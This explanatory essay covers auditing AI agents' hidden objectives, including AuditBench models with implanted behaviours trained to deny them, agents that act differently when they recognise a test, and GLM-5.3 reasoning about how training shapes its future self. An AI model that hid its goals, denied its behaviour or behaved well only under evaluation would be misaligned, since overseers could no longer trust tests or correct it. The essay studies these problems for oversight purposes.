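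Software vendors could also log the cost that each seller enters into its pricing program. These logs would have exposed the sellers in the simulation, because their algorithms used the true costs, but they wouldn't expose a seller that deliberately entered a false cost. Hartline and colleagues don't count that case as algorithmic collusion, since a person rather than the algorithm is responsible for the high price.

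The relevant cost of a sale includes the value of keeping the item to sell later, as with the phones on Swappa. An auditor who relies only on invoices, even accurate ones, could therefore mistake a price cut that the seller was right to reject for a profitable one. The auditor also needs evidence about stock and expected future prices.

### The case for judging outcomes

In the US, sellers that keep prices high in parallel currently break the law only if they have an agreement, and courts usually look for communication between them. One reason is that intent is hard to establish, and another is that courts have trouble designing a remedy. In 1988, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

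A regulator could require sellers to use pricing programs with low calibrated regret. Computer scientists already know how to build such programs. A program that passes up a profitable price cut to avoid retaliation would fail the audit, even if its operator never intended to collude. Hartline and colleagues deliberately count such behavior as collusion.

The audit has an advantage when nobody intended to collude. Fish and colleagues imagine merchants who ask a chatbot whether it would collude, are assured that it wouldn't, and let it set their prices in good faith. If the prices then rise as they did in the experiments, buyers pay more whatever the merchants intended. The prompts would contain only an instruction to maximize profit, and a neural network's code would reveal little about how it sets prices. Testing the program in advance may also miss behavior that appears only under real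 market conditions, whereas the audit uses records from the market itself.

There is also a technical reason to judge outcomes: an auditor can assess what a program did, but not what it might have done. Suppose a program secretly flips a coin before its first sale and then either competes or colludes forever. If it competes, its records will be the same as those of a program that always competes, however long the auditor watches. The 2025 paper uses this example to prove that no test based on one run's records can reliably estimate the regret a program would have on average across all its possible runs.

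An outcome test also fails some sellers that are not colluding. In the pricing game, a seller with a cost of 7.5 that charges 8 when its rival charges 8 gives up 20 a day in profit by pricing too low. If the auditor knows the seller's cost, the seller can fail the audit even though its customers benefit. Hartline and colleagues respond that a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use a program that optimizes badly. This doesn't apply to a seller willing to give up profit to gain customers or keep its goods affordable. Before treating a failed audit as a sign of collusion, an auditor therefore has to check whether the price substitutions that would have raised the seller's profit are mostly cuts or increases.

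## What an audit can conclude when several objectives fit

An auditor often has to give a verdict on an AI agent before the evidence has narrowed the agent's possible objectives to one. The auditor can still do so if the verdict would be the same for every remaining objective.

Suppose a buying agent negotiates with suppliers for its user, and some suppliers pay a commission to the company that built the agent. The agent compares deals by

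payoff = w × commission − price

where w is the weight it gives to its maker's income. The auditor assumes that w is a constant between 0 and 1, and accepts any w up to 0.2. In each case below, the agent had to choose between two deals for the same goods. One deal cost the user more but paid a commission of $100.

| Extra cost to the user | Agent's choice | Values of w that fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
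| $10 | Turned down the commission | 0 to 0.1 | Pass |
| $30 | Took the commission | 0.3 to 1 | Fail |
| $50 | Turned down the commission | 0 to 0.5 | Undecided |

When an agent's behavior only partially identifies its objective, an audit has three possible results. The agent passes if every objective in the identified set is acceptable and fails if none is. If only some are acceptable, the audit is inconclusive. When the auditor estimates the set from a limited record, they should apply this rule to a slightly larger set to allow for sampling error.

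### Rules that always give a verdict

An auditor can avoid undecided cases by choosing a default: either a lenient rule that passes any agent whose behavior has an innocent explanation, or a strict rule that fails any agent whose behavior has a guilty one. Suppose 100 agents face the $50 choice, and w is 0 for 70 of them, 0.4 for 20 and 0.6 for 10. Only the last 10 take the commission, so the other 90 share the same identified set, from 0 to 0.5.

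| Rule | Acceptable agents that fail | Unacceptable agents that pass | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Strict | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The lenient rule does less harm here unless a false pass is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But that calculation uses the true mix of agents, which the record doesn't show.

What an audit can conclude also depends on who can supply the missing evidence. In Hartline and colleagues' pricing audit, a seller gets the benefit of the doubt about its costs but not about demand at prices it never tried, because it could have tried them.

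A better test can remove the need for a default. If the auditor offers each agent the $100 commission at an extra cost of $20, agents with w below 0.2 will turn it down and those with w above 0.2 will take it. This choice still leaves a wide range of possible values for each agent, but it settles all 100 cases because the auditor only needs to know which side of the limit w is on.

### Reporting a set or a probability

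A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible objective, and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior. This always gives an answer, but the answer may come mostly from the prior.

Suppose two auditors see an agent turn down the $50 deal. The first began by treating all values of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so their probability that the agent is acceptable rises from 20% to 40%. The second began 95% confident that w was at most 0.2 and spread the remaining 5% evenly over the higher values, so their confidence rises to 98%. A million more refusals of the same deal would not bring the two estimates any closer, because every w up to 0.5 predicts those refusals equally well.

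Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, trace such disagreements to a part of the prior that no data can revise. An auditor can use the data to correct beliefs about how often the agent turns down the deal, but not beliefs about which of the values that fit the data is the true one.

A posterior can also look more precise than the evidence allows. With equal prior probabilities, the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.01 to 0.49, which is narrower than the identified set. The difference is small here, but the second auditor's interval would be much narrower. Molinari describes a general result by Moon and Schorfheide in which Bayesian intervals lie inside the identified set even with unlimited data.

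*Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) notes that when there are several unknowns, a flat prior, which gives every possibility the same probability, can still favor some values of each one. Suppose the $50 deal would also have paid $100 to a sister company, to which the agent gives a separate weight, v. Turning it down shows that w + v is at most 0.5. If all pairs of weights are equally likely beforehand, the probability that w is at most 0.2 is 64%, compared with 40% without the sister company. The agent made the same choice in both cases, so the auditor has no new evidence that it cares less about commissions.

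One solution is to apply Bayesian methods only to what the data can determine, such as how often the agent accepts each deal, and then report every objective that fits. Another is to repeat the analysis with many priors. Giacomini and Kitagawa summarize the results by the lowest and highest posterior probabilities across the priors. After the $50 refusal, the probability that w is acceptable ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the prior, so the case is undecided. The agent would pass if both the lowest and highest probabilities were close to 100%, and fail if both were close to 0%.

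An auditor may have good grounds for a prior. For example, if earlier investigations had established the mix of the 100 agents, an agent that turned down the $50 deal would have a 70 in 90 chance, or 78%, of being acceptable. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, develop a compromise for people who have some prior knowledge but don't trust it enough to rely on a single prior. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recommends reporting both the usual Bayesian set and the set that does not depend on the prior, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the data.

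### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply the Bayesian approach to language models. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from what the models wrote.

1. They gave the same prompt to a model before and after this training, and recorded both continuations.
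2. They converted each continuation into a list of numbers, called features, taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these features.
3. They started with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero for every weight.
4. They treated each pair of continuations as a choice in favor of the trained model's text, using the two-option version of softmax choice, and updated the weights.
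5. They repeated the update with new pairs for five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

Bou and colleagues tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On the largest, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's text in 77% of pairs. In a separate test on helpfulness, the figure was 73%. The models wrote one short continuation per prompt and had no opponent, so this was not a strategic setting.

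Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior, which falls as the distribution over the weights gets narrower. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it was −196 with a single round and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%. They conclude that the sequence of updates removed ambiguity that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

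The fall looks larger than it is because it is a total over all the weights. This model's internal states have 2,048 components, and if each has its own weight, a fall of 701 means that the variance of a typical weight shrank by about 29%.

The method can also report a narrow distribution when the data leave the weights undetermined, because it approximates the posterior by treating every weight as independent of the others. Suppose two features always rise and fall together. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and a reward that depends on either feature alone fits as well as one that depends on both. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, its variance under the exact posterior never falls much below 0.5, however many pairs the auditor collects. The approximation can't represent that one weight must be low if the other is high, so the variance it reports shrinks toward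 zero.

Training on the inferred reward gave better evidence. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the first round's estimate, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. When they used estimates from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The first estimate had explained the existing text but failed when training pushed the model toward new text. This test used only the average of the inferred rewards, so it doesn't show that every reward still plausible under the method would have worked.

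An auditor could also use the posterior's uncertainty to find inputs on which the inferred objective is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, this uncertainty was higher for a text from an altered prompt than for one from a clean prompt in 86 to 88% of comparisons. A toxicity classifier's score distinguished the two little better than chance.

### Finding an objective that is not on the list

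An auditor who starts with a list of candidates, such as the possible values of w, can rule out every unacceptable one and still be wrong if the true objective is not on the list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor without a list finds a hidden behavior. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some versions the behavior through examples and others through documents describing it. They also trained all of them, by one of two methods, not to admit the behavior when asked.

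The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits per model with each set.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
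| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote many different prompts for the investigator to use. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

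Tools that examined or changed the models' internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught with documents and given the weaker training against admissions. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. The hardest models to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%, had learned from examples and received the stronger training.

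Some behaviors appeared only in particular conversations. One model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting. When the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the versions given the weaker training. In another case, the investigator had good evidence, reports of a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, but wrongly concluded that the model was flattering users.

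An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behavior. Even the best tools missed the behavior in 42% of audits, with ten guesses allowed. The benchmark also can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, because all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. A more capable investigator would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

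### Agents that may recognize a test

An identified set describes an agent's objective only under the conditions in which the auditor observed the agent. Suppose the buying agent acts with w = 0 when it recognizes an audit and w = 0.4 otherwise. It will turn down the $20 deal in every audit, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that w is always at most 0.2.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as an identification problem. The argument has four premises.

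1. The auditor observes the agent in a finite set of situations.
2. The agent can respond to clues about whether it is in an evaluation.
3. Two different objectives lead to the same behavior in all the observed situations but not elsewhere.
4. The auditor sees only the agent's inputs and outputs.

The probability of any record depends on the auditor's inputs and on how likely the agent is to give each response. If two objectives imply the same response probabilities in the observed situations, each possible record is as likely under one as under the other, so no test based on the records can tell them apart.

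This reasoning is valid, but the third premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. That premise can also be true of an agent that never recognizes a test, since any agent might behave differently in a situation nobody has tried. How serious the problem is depends on whether an auditor can justify rejecting one of the premises.

An auditor who has observed a finite number of situations can draw conclusions about untested ones by assuming something that connects them to the tested ones. If w is the same for every deal, the $20 choice is enough to resolve the question, and the third premise is false for any two objectives on opposite sides of the limit. Santos-Grueiro accepts that restricting the possible objectives enough would make the agent's objective identifiable again.

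An auditor can also draw a conclusion from a limited random sample of the agent's real use, even if the sample doesn't reveal the agent's objective. If an auditor checks 3,000 of the agent's actual deals, chosen at random, and finds none in which it overpaid to earn a commission, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent overpays for this reason in fewer than 1 deal in 1,000.

*Awareness of evaluation.* If an agent responds to clues that it is being tested, its w may not be constant, so the $20 choice is no longer conclusive. A random sample of its real deals is still good evidence, as long as the agent can't tell which deals the auditor will check. But its behavior in audits is not a sample of its behavior in use, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout had visible guardrails,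 but only half of the later layouts did. One agent always avoided the lava, and another took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. On the later layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. An auditor who had removed the guardrails from a few tests would have found the difference.

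The agent may have learned a habit that depends on some feature the tests share, without understanding that it is in a test. The auditor's records would look the same if it did understand.

Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that language models can follow such a rule. It learned to answer with one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It chose the right label every time on new questions, but when he reworded the announcements, it did so only 15.9% of the time. In two thirds of cases it gave neither label, and in 959 of the other 960 it gave the evaluation label, even when the announcement described real use. The model had learned to react to particular words rather than to the difference between a test and real use. The experiment shows that a small model can follow such a rule if someone trains it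 to, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a rule.

There is better evidence that models think about evaluation without anyone training them to. OpenAI reports that late in one kind of reinforcement learning, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers found it hard to say whether a model believed it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a safety test may also wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions, so awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better.

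Models can also reason about training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a model that occasionally considered how its actions would influence later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely. The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the test environments did not mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, so the report isn't evidence of a harmful objective. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to avoid having training change them. Good behavior during training would then fit both a model that shares its developers' goals and one that doesn't.

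How far an agent's behavior can differ between tests and real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on this difference from how much information the agent's surroundings give it about whether it is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common and the agent can guess correctly 55% of the time, the frequency of any action can differ between them by at most about 10 percentage points. More realistic tests lower this limit. But a difference of 10 percentage points would still be far too large for an action that does serious harm, so realistic tests alone may not be enough to justify passing the agent.

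The premise that an auditor can't examine an agent's internals doesn't hold when the auditor has access to the model. Two agents that behave identically in every test may process information differently, and an agent that responds to a clue has to register it somewhere internally. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity, including the ability to change it during a test.

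A model may recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often held useful information about their opponents without acting on it. An auditor therefore has to alter the model's internal signal that it is in a test and see whether its behavior changes. The mixed results for internal tools in AuditBench suggest that such methods are not yet reliable enough to settle the question alone.

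### Evidence that narrows the set

Different kinds of evidence rule out different explanations of the buying agent's good behavior.

| Evidence | What it could rule out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Varied incentives | Any constant w that predicts different choices | w changes when the agent recognizes a test |
| Data from real use | The agent often overpays outside audits | It overpays in rare or new kinds of deal |
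| Records of training | Training directly rewarded the agent for commissions | It learned to favor commissions in some indirect way |
| Interpretability | Information about commissions influences the agent's choices | The tools missed part of that influence |

Varied incentives are the easiest of these to arrange, because an auditor can choose the deals just as it can choose an agent's opponents. The auditor should also vary features unrelated to the objective, such as the test's wording and format. If the agent turns down a deal in one format and accepts the same deal in another, a constant w can't explain its behavior.

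Data from real use show how the agent behaves in deployment, which may differ from how it behaves in tests, but the auditor can't choose which deals the agent sees. If no supplier ever offered a commission for an overpriced deal, the records would look the same for any value of w. Harm may also occur before anyone detects it.

Training records can provide evidence that no longer exists in the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a hidden goal would escape detection in a finished model only if the model avoided obviously bad actions and evaluators couldn't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version's reasoning might have been easier to understand.

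- *Checkpoint evaluations* test versions of the model saved during training. They could reveal a goal that was visible for a time and then disappeared from view.
- *Data inspections* examine the training examples, the rewards and the model's behavior during training. They could show whether training repeatedly rewarded the model for pursuing the wrong goal.
- *Process reviews* examine what the developer did when something went wrong. If the developer kept retraining the model until it passed a test, passing that test says less about the model's goals.

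Apollo Research plans to assess models during training, though it says it is very uncertain whether hidden goals would be easier to detect then. Training records would not reveal a goal that never became visible. Models like GLM-5.3 still strengthen the case for keeping these records, because they can include the reasoning behind a model's good behavior.

When unacceptable objectives still fit, the operator can limit what the agent can do. If w is at most 0.5 and the operator bans commissions above $10, the agent will never cost its user more than $5 extra on a deal. That guarantee fails if the agent has a higher w outside the audit. A maximum price set by the user and enforced by software the agent can't change limits the user's loss on a purchase, whatever the agent's objective is.
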